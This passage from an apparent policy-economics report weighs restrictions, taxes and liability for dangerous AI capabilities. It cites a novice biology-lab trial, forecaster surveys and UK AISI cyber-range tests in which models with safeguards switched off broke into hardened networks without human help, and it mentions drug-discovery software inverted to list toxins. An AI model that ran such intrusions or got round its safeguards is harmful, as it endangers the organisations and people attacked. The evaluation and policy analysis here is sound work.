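The evidence is better for some inputs than for others. Census and education data give a fair idea of how many people have the means, and past pandemics show how many might die. Righetti rated the evidence on how many people would try as low, and noted that security services may have private data. Experts also disagreed about how hard the laboratory work is, but an experiment can measure that.

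### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A random 77 had access to the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without language models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

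Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

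Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The completion rate was therefore slightly lower with access, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

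The participants' records suggest why the benefit was modest. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

The trial's great strength is that its comparison group lets it measure p₁ − p₀ directly. But the researchers chose the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was no difference.

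Real attackers would also face different conditions. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did simplified tasks separately, without linking them into one project. This made success easier than it would be outside a laboratory. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while a determined attacker might continue for a year. The trial also could not measure how many people would want to try.

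The trial's models are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through, but developers have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced systems. The trial therefore provides a starting point for mid-2025 but does not establish the present value of p₁.

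### What forecasters expected

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average.

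The institute later asked a similar group for forecasts that could be checked against results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 forecasters predicted the results of the novice trial before seeing them. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians, 8% and 16%, were closest to the results. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, although they knew the laboratory work best.

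The experts overestimated both how well novices would do alone and how much language models would help them. This was only one small trial, but it matters for any estimate that relies on expert opinion, including Righetti's, which drew on the institute's earlier survey for its laboratory success rates.

Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 did not change them and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so part of that risk does not depend on what novices can do.

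Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a more worrying trial result would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of a language-model group succeeded and only 5% of an internet group did, the median estimate would be 0.7%. If the models again gave no large benefit, it would be 0.3%. Forecasters therefore expected a fivefold rise in laboratory success to roughly double the risk. A regulator who multiplied all biological risk by five would greatly overstate the harm that access adds.

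After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of a language-model group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That would keep the rise below Righetti's ten points for years. But Parry and colleagues note that AI has been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

### Break-ins to computer networks

Laboratory work requires a person to handle materials, but an AI model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. Testers can therefore observe whole attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests.

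The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a series of such ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on its range "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests on a much harder network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

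*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

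The low price affects a as well as p₁. At $168 a run, a thief could attack 100 networks for $16,800. Even if each attack were unlikely to succeed, more people might find it worthwhile to try, and each could try more often.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe what someone could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model, not what an ordinary customer can do. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI says its ranges in general lack active defenders and defensive software and do not penalise models for setting off alerts. A real company's security team might notice the intruder and shut it out within the 15 hours that a typical run took.

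All 12 runs also attacked the same network. The 12 successes are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually break into that network, but little evidence of how success varies among the thousands of different networks that hospitals and companies run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware, and found that GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

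Unlike the novice trial, these tests have no group attempting the same attack without the model, so they measure p₁ under test conditions but leave p₀ unknown. For an amateur, p₀ may be close to zero, in which case nearly all of p₁ would be added harm. A professional team might already be able to break into such a network, in which case the model mainly saves it time and money. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures do show how much the newer models add for someone who already has the older one.

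A break-in also does no damage until the attacker steals, encrypts or destroys something, so the range results do not measure L. The damage depends partly on how well organisations prepare. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. If they improve their backups and defences, both p₁ and L will fall.

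### Putting deaths in money

The test compares deaths with the gains of safe users, so both must be in the same unit. Economists usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

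Economists infer these payments from surveys, from the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs, or from what people spend on safety equipment. The $10 million figure applies to small risks spread over many people, which are what most safety rules change. It is not the amount that someone would accept to die.

Righetti valued 12,000 added deaths a year at about $100 billion, or $8.3 million per death. OpenAI's safety framework uses $100 billion of damage as a threshold for "severe harm", so by Righetti's estimate, AI that gave attackers this much help would meet it.

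The method is less reliable for catastrophes, because people's choices about bicycle helmets and dangerous jobs are weak evidence of what they would pay to prevent an epidemic that might kill their whole family and overwhelm the hospitals. A death in an epidemic that kills millions may harm society more than a death in a road accident, because the institutions that would normally help the survivors may also fail. The estimated value of preventing a death also rises with income, so an analyst who used each country's own value would count a death in a poor country for less. Using one value for everyone avoids this, but that value no longer reflects what each person would pay.

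### When rare disasters dominate

A few years of insurance claims are enough to estimate roughly what car accidents cost on average, because the losses are similar in size. Average losses are much harder to estimate when the largest are thousands of times the typical one.

In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in damage makes an attack five times rarer:

| Damage from one attack | Attacks per year | Expected harm per year |
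|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | $100 million |
| $10 million | 20 | $200 million |
| $100 million | 4 | $400 million |
| $1 billion | 0.8 | $800 million |
| $10 billion | 0.16 | $1.6 billion |
| $100 billion | 0.032 | $3.2 billion |

The total is $6.3 billion a year, and about half of it comes from an attack that happens once in 31 years on average. There is a 73% chance that ten years of records contain no such attack. In that case, even if the records covered all smaller attacks accurately, the average would be $3.1 billion a year, which is far too low. If the records contained one such attack, the average would be $13.1 billion, which is far too high.

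The total also depends on the largest attack the table includes. A further row for trillion-dollar attacks, a fifth as frequent as those in the row before, would add $6.4 billion and double the total. Such an attack would happen about once in 156 years, so a new technology's record would be too short to show whether that row belongs in the table.

The same problem applies to Righetti's results. The 14,000 deaths a year with AI are the simulation's median, and the 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. A welfare calculation should use the mean, which gives full weight to the rare cases with enormous losses. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve, the mean is about four times the median. The added deaths then come to about 50,000 a year, valued at more than $400 billion.

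### Whether such figures are only guesses

Critics can fairly say that multiplying six uncertain numbers gives a guess that looks like a measurement. Righetti acknowledges much of this, citing two studies of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, that used similar models and reached very different conclusions. Forecasts of such rare events are hard to check against past data. Officials who already favour a ban, or companies that want to sell, can also choose inputs that give the answer they want.

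But someone still has to decide who gets access, and every decision implies a view about the harm. A government that leaves a technology open is acting as if h is low, even if it has never estimated it. Writing down the inputs lets other people see which ones the decision depends on and challenge them. The novice trial could correct the forecasts only because the forecasters had given figures.

It also helps to calculate how much risk a safeguard must remove to justify its cost, because this is a much narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. If preventing a death is worth $8.3 million, a safeguard on AI models that costs $1 billion a year would be worth having if it prevented 120 expected deaths a year. For an epidemic that would kill a million people, the break-even value is a reduction in the yearly chance of 0.012 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,300. In Righetti's central estimate,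 AI adds 0.85 percentage points, so the safeguard would need to remove only about one seventieth of the added risk. Using the low ends of Righetti's ranges, 0.02% without AI and 0.15% with it, the safeguard would need to remove about a tenth. Someone who opposes it must therefore argue that even those low figures are too high, or that the safeguard would hardly work.

Break-even values are less useful when the imagined loss is extreme. If the epidemic would kill a billion people, the same safeguard pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the epidemic by 1 in 8.3 million. No experiment or survey can show whether a safeguard does that, so a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any expense. The estimated number of deaths then needs as much evidence as the probability.

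In the running example, the restriction is the best policy when h is between about $260,000 and $49 million. If a successful attack does $200 million of damage, that range corresponds to access raising the chance of success by between 0.13 and 24.5 percentage points. A trial as large as that of Hong and colleagues, with the same results, would be strong evidence against a rise of 24.5 points, and so against a ban. It could not show whether the rise was above 0.13 points, the threshold between open access and the restriction. Detecting so small a difference would take more than half a million participants in each group.

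## Choosing between taxes, liability and restrictions

A government can try to reduce harm without deciding who gets access. It can tax access and let people choose whether to pay, or leave access open and hold those who do harm liable afterwards. Neither method requires officials to tell safe users from dangerous ones in advance, so a restriction is worthwhile only if it does better than both.

### Charging everyone the same

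In the running example, a million users cause $2,000 million of expected harm, an average of $2,000 each. If the government charges every user that amount, the safe users all give up the technology, because they gain only $1,000 each from it. The dangerous users gain $10,000 each, so they all pay and keep using it. The safe users' benefit is lost while the harm stays the same, so welfare falls from minus $999.1 million to minus $1,999 million.

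The table shows welfare, in millions of dollars, under other charges. Revenue does not affect the totals, because the government gains what users pay.

| Charge per user | Who still buys | h = $20 million | h = $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1,000 | Everyone | −999.1 | 800.9 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | Only dangerous users | −1,999 | −199 |
| Above $10,000 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

A charge below $1,000 changes nobody's behaviour, and one above $10,000 amounts to a ban. If h is $2 million, the average harm is $200, and a $200 charge would raise $200 million without preventing any attacks.

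The charge fails because the people who value the technology most also do the most harm with it. This relation between value and harm is called selection, and in this example it is positive. When selection is negative, a charge can work very well. If each dangerous user gained only $500, a $600 charge would deter all of them and none of the safe users. Welfare would then be $999.9 million, as high as under perfect screening.

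Fake social media accounts may be a case of negative selection. Anderljung and Hazell mention proposals to charge a small subscription for each account, because propagandists need many accounts that look authentic. A dollar a month matters little to someone with one account, but a campaign with 100,000 accounts would pay $100,000 a month, and many of those accounts may be worth less than a dollar a month to the campaign.

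Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best uniform charge when people do different amounts of harm. It is an average of each user's harm, weighted by how strongly that user responds to the price:

t = (h₁ × r₁ + h₂ × r₂ + …) ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Here t is the charge per unit, h₁ is the harm the first user does with each unit, and r₁ is the number of units that user gives up when the price rises by a dollar.

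Teaching notes by Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, derive the rule by considering a slight increase in the charge. Some people then buy a little less. Each unit they give up was worth its production cost plus the charge, so society loses an amount equal to the charge but avoids the harm that unit would have done. The best charge therefore equals the average harm of the units people give up. The harm done by units they still buy doesn't affect it.

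The average harm in the fertiliser example is $20 a bag. If a higher price is as likely to deter the bomber as a farmer, the best charge is about $20. If it is half as likely to deter the bomber, the best charge is about $10. If the bomber will pay any price, the best charge is zero, because any charge would stop only farmers.

The rule changes when one person's use affects another's demand. Struyven gives an example with two drivers on a congested road, the case Diamond studied. A toll makes one driver use the road less, but the other, who responds mainly to crowding, then uses it more. The best toll in this example is zero, even though each driver's use harms the other. Something similar could happen with software that finds weaknesses in computer networks. If a charge leads hospitals to stop checking their own networks, the attackers who still pay for the software will find easier targets.

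Green and Sheshinski (1976) point out in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* that reaching the full optimum generally requires a different tax for each person. A government that knew enough to tax the bomber $20 million could simply refuse the sale. But they also show that a government can sometimes do better by taxing a related good. A bomb needs a detonator as well as fertiliser, and few farmers need detonators, so a rule on detonators would burden far fewer honest people than a rule on fertiliser.

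### When nobody knows who causes the harm

To apply Diamond's rule, a regulator must know how strongly the people who do the most harm respond to the price. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Zi Yang Kang asks what a regulator should do without that knowledge.

The title of Kang's paper comes from a 1974 article by Martin Weitzman, who compared a fixed price with a fixed quantity when the regulator is unsure of the costs and benefits. He found that the better choice depends on how steeply costs and benefits change with quantity. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later objected that a flexible enough price schedule can do better than a fixed quantity. Kang therefore lets the regulator choose any price schedule. The price of each additional unit can rise, fall or become infinite, and an infinite price acts as a limit on quantity.

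Kang's regulator knows how much people want the good and how much harm a unit does on average across users, but not which users do the harm. The regulator compares schedules by the welfare each would produce in the worst case consistent with those facts. For goods that harm others, the best schedule depends on what the regulator knows about selection:

| What the regulator knows about selection | Best policy |
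|---|---|
| Nothing | A ceiling on quantity, with no tax below it |
| Positive: people who want more tend to do more harm per unit | The same ceiling |
| Negative: people who want more tend to do less harm per unit | A tax per unit equal to the average harm |

In an invented example, ten people use a technology. Nine use one unit a month each and the tenth uses 11. The regulator knows that harm per unit averages $2 across the ten people, counting each person equally. If everyone does the same harm per unit, their 20 units do $40 of harm a month. If the nine do no harm and the tenth does $20 a unit, the average is still $2, but the total is $220. This is the worst case for that average because the heaviest user does all the harm.

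In the worst case, total harm depends only on the largest quantity anyone uses. A ceiling of three units lowers that harm from $220 to $60. A tax that made the nine light users cut back would not lower it, and they would lose something they value. The best policy therefore leaves everyone below the ceiling alone. Lowering the ceiling by one unit prevents $20 of worst-case harm, so the regulator should keep lowering it until the heavy user values the next unit to be cut at $20 more than it costs to make.

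Negative selection rules out the case in which the heavy user does all the harm. In the worst remaining case, everyone does the same $2 of harm per unit, and by Pigou's reasoning a tax of $2 per unit is best.

For many technologies, people either have access or don't, so the only possible ceilings are zero and one. Kang analyzes this case for goods that benefit others, where the choice under unknown selection is between a mandate and no intervention. For harmful goods, the corresponding choice is between a ban and open access, and a ban is better when average harm exceeds average private surplus. In the running example, those averages are $2,000 and about $1,001, so the regulator would choose a ban. If h is $2 million, average harm is $200, so the regulator would choose open access. A tax that some buyers are still willing to pay could leave all the dangerous buyers in the market, as the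 $2,000 charge does.

### How much depends on the worst case

A regulator who prepares for the worst case ignores how likely it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tenth person does all the harm and a 90% chance that everyone does the same. Taking one unit from the heavy user then prevents $3.80 of expected harm, compared with $20 in the worst case, so a regulator who maximised expected welfare would set a much looser ceiling or none.

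The worst-case rule can also be too strict under negative selection. In the version of the running example where dangerous users gain only $500, average harm is still $2,000. A $2,000 tax deters everyone, although a $600 tax would deter only the dangerous users. To choose $600, the regulator would have to know that the users who value the technology least do all the harm, not just the general direction of selection.

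Kang (2024), in *Optimal Indirect Regulation of Externalities*, studied a regulator who knows exactly how demand and harm are related. If the people who want guns most also do the most harm on average, a ban is best when that harm is high enough, and a ceiling on quantity may be best when it is somewhat lower. But for driving, Kang used existing estimates of demand and emissions and found that the best policy was a tax whose rate falls as people drive more. It did 9.5% better than the best uniform tax, a gain of $2.5 million a year.

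The same paper shows that the welfare lost under the best uniform tax equals the variance in harm caused by different users. Letting the tax rate vary with consumption recovers only the part of that loss explained by differences in how much people consume. The harm from fertiliser varies far more between users than the harm from smoke, so a tax suits fertiliser less well.

The case for a ceiling is also weaker when there is a limit to how much harm one unit can do. Kang shows that if the external benefit of a unit has a known maximum, the best policy under unknown selection is a subsidy with two rates. By the same reasoning, if the harm has a known maximum, the best policy is a low tax on the first units and a higher tax, equal to that maximum, on the rest. If a unit can do $20 million of damage, the higher rate is large enough to act as a ceiling anyway.

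Concentrated harm is common enough that the worst case deserves some weight. *Prices vs. Quantities* cites research showing that 8% of American drinkers account for 51% of the drinks, and that harm from alcohol rises steeply with consumption. Governments also like limits for reasons unrelated to selection. For example, Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued that a limit on quantity makes violations easier to detect.

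### Why a ceiling is not vetting

A ceiling on purchases applies to every buyer, so sellers do not have to judge why someone is buying. Kang proves that no price schedule can make buyers reveal how much harm they do, because that harm does not affect what they want for themselves. A bomber who was asked would give whichever answer led to the best terms. Kang's examples of ceilings are American laws that let each person buy one gun a month, or a limited amount of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people also use to make methamphetamine.

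Kang's theorem implies that a regulator with no evidence about buyers from outside the sale should not assume that a tax is better than a ceiling. Vetting relies on such evidence, including an applicant's employer, criminal record or stated purpose, so the theorem does not establish whether vetting would be better than a ceiling.

Caps on use work best when causing harm takes more of the good than ordinary use does. Making methamphetamine, for example, takes far more cold medicine than treating a cold. But breaking into a company's network with an AI model may take very little use of the model. In AISI's tests, the typical break-in used $168 worth of GPT-6.2 Astra, and an honest software team can easily use more than that. A cap low enough to stop the attacker would stop the team first, and a tax wouldn't deter an attacker who expected to steal millions. Stopping the attacker without stopping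 the team requires a rule based on who the user is or what they request.

### Making people pay for the harm they do

Under liability, anyone can use the technology, but people who harm others must compensate them. According to *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), whether liability or safety regulation works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those who do harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

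Two of the four considerations favour liability for a general technology. Dangerous users know their own plans better than any official. If they expected to pay for all the harm they caused, they would give up those plans, and safe users could carry on. Liability may also be cheap to run, since the courts deal only with people who have done harm. In the running example, the courts would have at most 100 defendants, while a licensing office would have to examine a million applicants.

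The other two considerations undo much of this. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people who cannot pay in full for the harm they do. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so acts as if the accident would cost no more than that. Such people take up dangerous activities too readily and then take too little care. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

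Suppose a company with $1 million of assets has a 2% chance of causing $20 million of damage, and could halve that chance by spending $100,000. The precaution would prevent $200,000 of damage on average. Under strict liability, a rule that makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, it would save the company only $10,000 on average, because the company can't pay more than it owns. The company would therefore take the precaution only if its assets exceeded $10 million.

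Under a negligence rule, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take proper care. Taking the precaution therefore frees it from liability, which makes the precaution worthwhile for a company with at least $5 million in assets. But because the company then pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, it is too willing to engage in the activity.

People with few assets also have little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government can make insurance or a minimum level of assets compulsory. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005), either requirement can improve people's decisions but may also shut out those with little money. Insurance can also make people less careful if the insurer cannot see what precautions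 they take. A minimum-asset rule restricts access by wealth. In the running example, each user would need at least $20 million to cover the harm a dangerous user might do, and that requirement would exclude nearly every safe user too.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, object that earlier writers treated escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as the same problem. The difference affects the remedy. If courts catch only one injurer in ten, they can in principle restore the incentive to take care by demanding ten times the damage, but this doesn't work against someone who could not pay the original amount.

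Attackers often have little money and a low chance of being caught, which both weaken liability. Suppose each dangerous user in the running example has $50,000 and a 10% chance of being caught. The expected payment is $5,000, less than the $10,000 gain, so liability deters none of them. Prison can deter people who have no money, and the police can arrest someone for an attempt before any damage occurs. But prison does little to deter an attacker who works from a country that will not hand over suspects, or one who expects to die in the attack.

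In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) compared liability with a tax on expected harm. He noted that under strict liability the state does not have to estimate expected harm, because injurers pay for whatever harm occurs. In his model, the best policy uses liability fully and adds a tax only to make up for the cases in which no one sues. If victims sued over 70% of the harm, the tax would cover the other 30%. For a technology with a few hidden attackers, however, nearly all the harm might go without a lawsuit, and policy would again rely mainly on the uniform tax, with all its faults.

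Liability can still be useful alongside a restriction. Shavell (1983) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both generally has advantages. Regulators set imperfect rules because they lack knowledge, and liability does too little to deter injurers who cannot pay for the harm or who escape suit. A licensing requirement can stop many of the attackers who would never pay damages, while the threat of liability can make licence-holders who would otherwise be careless look after what they buy.

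### Suing the developer instead

If the attacker has no money or cannot be found, victims might sue the company that supplied the technology. The developer of a leading AI model is easy to find and has far more money than most of its users. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also see what users do with the model.

Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a US law that lets cardholders challenge any unauthorised charge above $50, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security. This works because a bank sees every payment, customers notice and report fraud, and one stolen card cannot ruin the bank. Developer liability could work similarly for scams and ordinary break-ins that people carry out with a hosted model.

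Liability can also make a developer too cautious. In the running example, suppose the developer must pay for all the harm its users do. With the screening rule in place, the remaining dangerous users cause $400 million of harm, and the safe users' gains, which include the developer's profit, total $979.9 million. If the developer keeps half of those gains, it earns $490 million before damages and stays in business. If it keeps only a third, it would earn $327 million, which is less than the damages, so it withdraws the technology, even though supplying it would raise welfare by $580.1 million compared with a ban. The developer makes the right decision under liability only if it keeps at least 41% of the gains.

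*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) examines whether regulation can usefully supplement lawsuits in this situation, where an activity is worth more to society than to the firm that carries it out, before counting the harm. One way to combine the two would be to excuse a developer that followed an approved screening rule from paying for the attacks that got past it. The regulator would then need to choose a good rule, which again raises the problem of what officials know.

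Courts would also have to work out how much harm the developer's product had added. The bomber in the earlier example would succeed 60% of the time with fertiliser and 50% of the time without it. If the seller pays for every bombing in which someone used its fertiliser, it pays six times the harm that access added. If it pays nothing whenever the bomber could have used something else, it pays too little. For an AI model, the court would have to judge what the attacker could have done with a search engine or a rival's product instead.

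Even the richest developer cannot pay for a large enough disaster. At $8.3 million per death, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost $8.3 trillion. As with Shavell's electricity company, the developer's incentive to prevent the epidemic stops growing once the damages are large enough to bankrupt it. Much smaller damages would bankrupt a small company that publishes open weights. Since that company cannot control the model after release, liability could affect its decision to publish but very little after that.

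Lawsuits against developers work best when the harms are frequent, traceable and small compared with the developer's assets. Developers would still not have to pay for much of the harm from rare disasters, which may account for most of the expected harm.

### The case for liability over bans

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to liability. In its model, businesses choose between two versions of a general technology, scientists choose which version to improve, and nobody knows at first whether either is harmful. Gans finds that if a version turns out to do harm, liability is at least as good as a tax, a tax is at least as good as a ban on using that version, and a ban on use is better than a ban on research.

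To illustrate the ranking, suppose each user of a technology causes $150 of harm and gains $100 from it now, but would gain $200 after successful research. A ban on research is worst because people keep using the present form, at a net social loss of $50 each. A ban on use prevents that loss but also removes any reason to do the research. Under a $150 tax, nobody uses the present form, but scientists can still hope to sell the improved one, which would bring a net gain of $50 per user.

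Liability can improve on the tax because it also covers the other version of the technology, whose harm is still uncertain. Gans assumes that the government taxes only a technology it knows to be harmful. Users then switch to the untested version without considering that it may be harmful too. Under liability, they consider that risk because they would have to pay for the harm.

Gans allows for injurers who cannot pay full damages, but assumes that courts can take the whole surplus that users and suppliers gain from the technology. He acknowledges that actual courts may hold only users or only suppliers liable, which would leave less money for compensation. In his main case, he also assumes that the harm is less than twice the value of the technology in its current form. If the harm exceeds the value of even the improved form, the case for prohibition becomes stronger.

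Deliberate attacks are far outside that range. A dangerous user in the running example gains $10,000 and causes $20 million of harm, so taking the whole gain would cover 0.05% of the damage. The only prior restrictions Gans studies are also bans on a whole technology, not licences that admit some users and refuse others. His argument is a good reason to prefer liability to a ban when ordinary businesses cause the harm and can pay for much of it, but it is weaker against a restriction aimed at people who will not be there to pay.

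### Acting later in the chain

Lawsuits come at the end of what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain. Someone obtains the capability to do harm and misuses it, the misuse harms people, and others respond. A government can limit the capability, block the harm before it reaches the victims, or punish the person responsible and compensate the victims afterwards.

One argument for acting later is that measures are usually better targeted when more facts are available. An AI developer often cannot tell whether a question about a network's weak points comes from a thief or an engineer, but once somebody has copied the files and demanded a ransom, their intent is clear. In the test's notation, waiting tends to raise d, the share of dangerous users stopped, relative to f, the share of safe users wrongly excluded.

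Fake emails that trick people into revealing passwords are a good case for waiting. Their text can look just like honest marketing, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse many harmless requests. Later, the recipient's mail system can check where the message came from, and a bank can question an unusual payment before it goes through.

Waiting to intervene is a poor choice when later steps cannot prevent the damage. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of nuclear weapons, which are so hard to defend against that governments try to stop others from acquiring them. Anderljung and Hazell think limits on capabilities deserve more consideration in such cases, and also when the potential harm is very large or a well-targeted limit is available.

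Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions, but the choice of which capability to limit matters. In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in drug-discovery software so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on an ordinary 2015 laptop, the software listed more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours and predicted that some would be deadlier than known nerve agents. The researchers had built it from public data and code, so others could build their own. Anderljung and Hazell see some value in controlling access to such software, but think controls on the materials and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter more. An attacker needs the substance as well as a design, and far fewer people have a legitimate reason to order a nerve agent than to use drug-discovery software.

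Some early measures make later ones more effective. A developer can keep records of what its model produces, or add a hidden statistical pattern to the text so that a detector can recognise it. Neither restricts honest users, although the records may reduce privacy. If these measures help the police to trace an attacker, they also reduce the chance of escaping suit, one of Shavell's two obstacles to liability. But a detector is of little use unless it is accurate. Anderljung and Hazell reported in 2023 that an OpenAI tool recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The ratio of these rates is about 3 to 1, compared with 40 to 1 for the screening rule in the running example.

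Later defences also affect whether a restriction is worthwhile, because h should include only the harm they fail to prevent. Suppose each dangerous user would cause $2 million of harm, but mail filters and bank checks prevent 90% of it. Then h falls to $200,000, below the level of about $260,000 at which the screening rule becomes worthwhile, so open access is the best policy. If the same defences cut h from $20 million to $2 million, the screening rule remains the best of the three policies, but a ban is no longer better than open access.

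## Screening users and uses, and counting what safe users lose

The welfare test depends heavily on d and f, the shares of dangerous and safe users that a restriction stops, and these depend on how well someone can tell the two groups apart before any harm happens. There are two ways to do this. Vetting checks who users are, where they work and what they want the technology for. Filtering examines each request, whoever sent it, and often the answer too. Anderljung and Hazell call these user restrictions and usage restrictions, respectively. A fertiliser merchant vets buyers by asking for a farm's registration number, and filters orders by querying one for fifty times what the farm could spread.

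Each method can catch things the other misses. Vetting would approve an engineer who works honestly all year and then attacks a former employer, but a filter might flag the unusual request. A filter cannot distinguish a thief's question about malware from the same question asked by the hospital the thief has just robbed, but knowing the user's employer helps. Filters can also be crude. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

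### How OpenAI vets people for cybersecurity work

OpenAI combines the two methods by applying ordinary safeguards to everyone and giving people who pass vetting models that refuse less. Its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI takes applications from individuals, companies and governments.

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register two secure ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. The applicant then goes through an identity check, which includes government identification according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also weighs the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It may still refuse someone who completes every step.

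OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer route for companies. A company fills in a form, and Persona, a verification firm, asks for proof that it is a real business. OpenAI then does its own checks and decides which level the company qualifies for. Even after approval, access stays off until an administrator at the company turns it on for particular staff or projects.

Blue reduces refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol, for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red is for more dangerous work, such as finding a network's weak points by attacking it with the owner's permission. It gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models that broke into AISI's hardest test network. Access to a newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Only organisations can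 apply for Red. At both levels, users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

OpenAI's terms for organisations let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Individuals can lose access if they turn off the extra account security, lose their only qualifying key or drop the paid plan. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, they must then fix the problem and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In one case, OpenAI corrected an error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and invited them to reapply.

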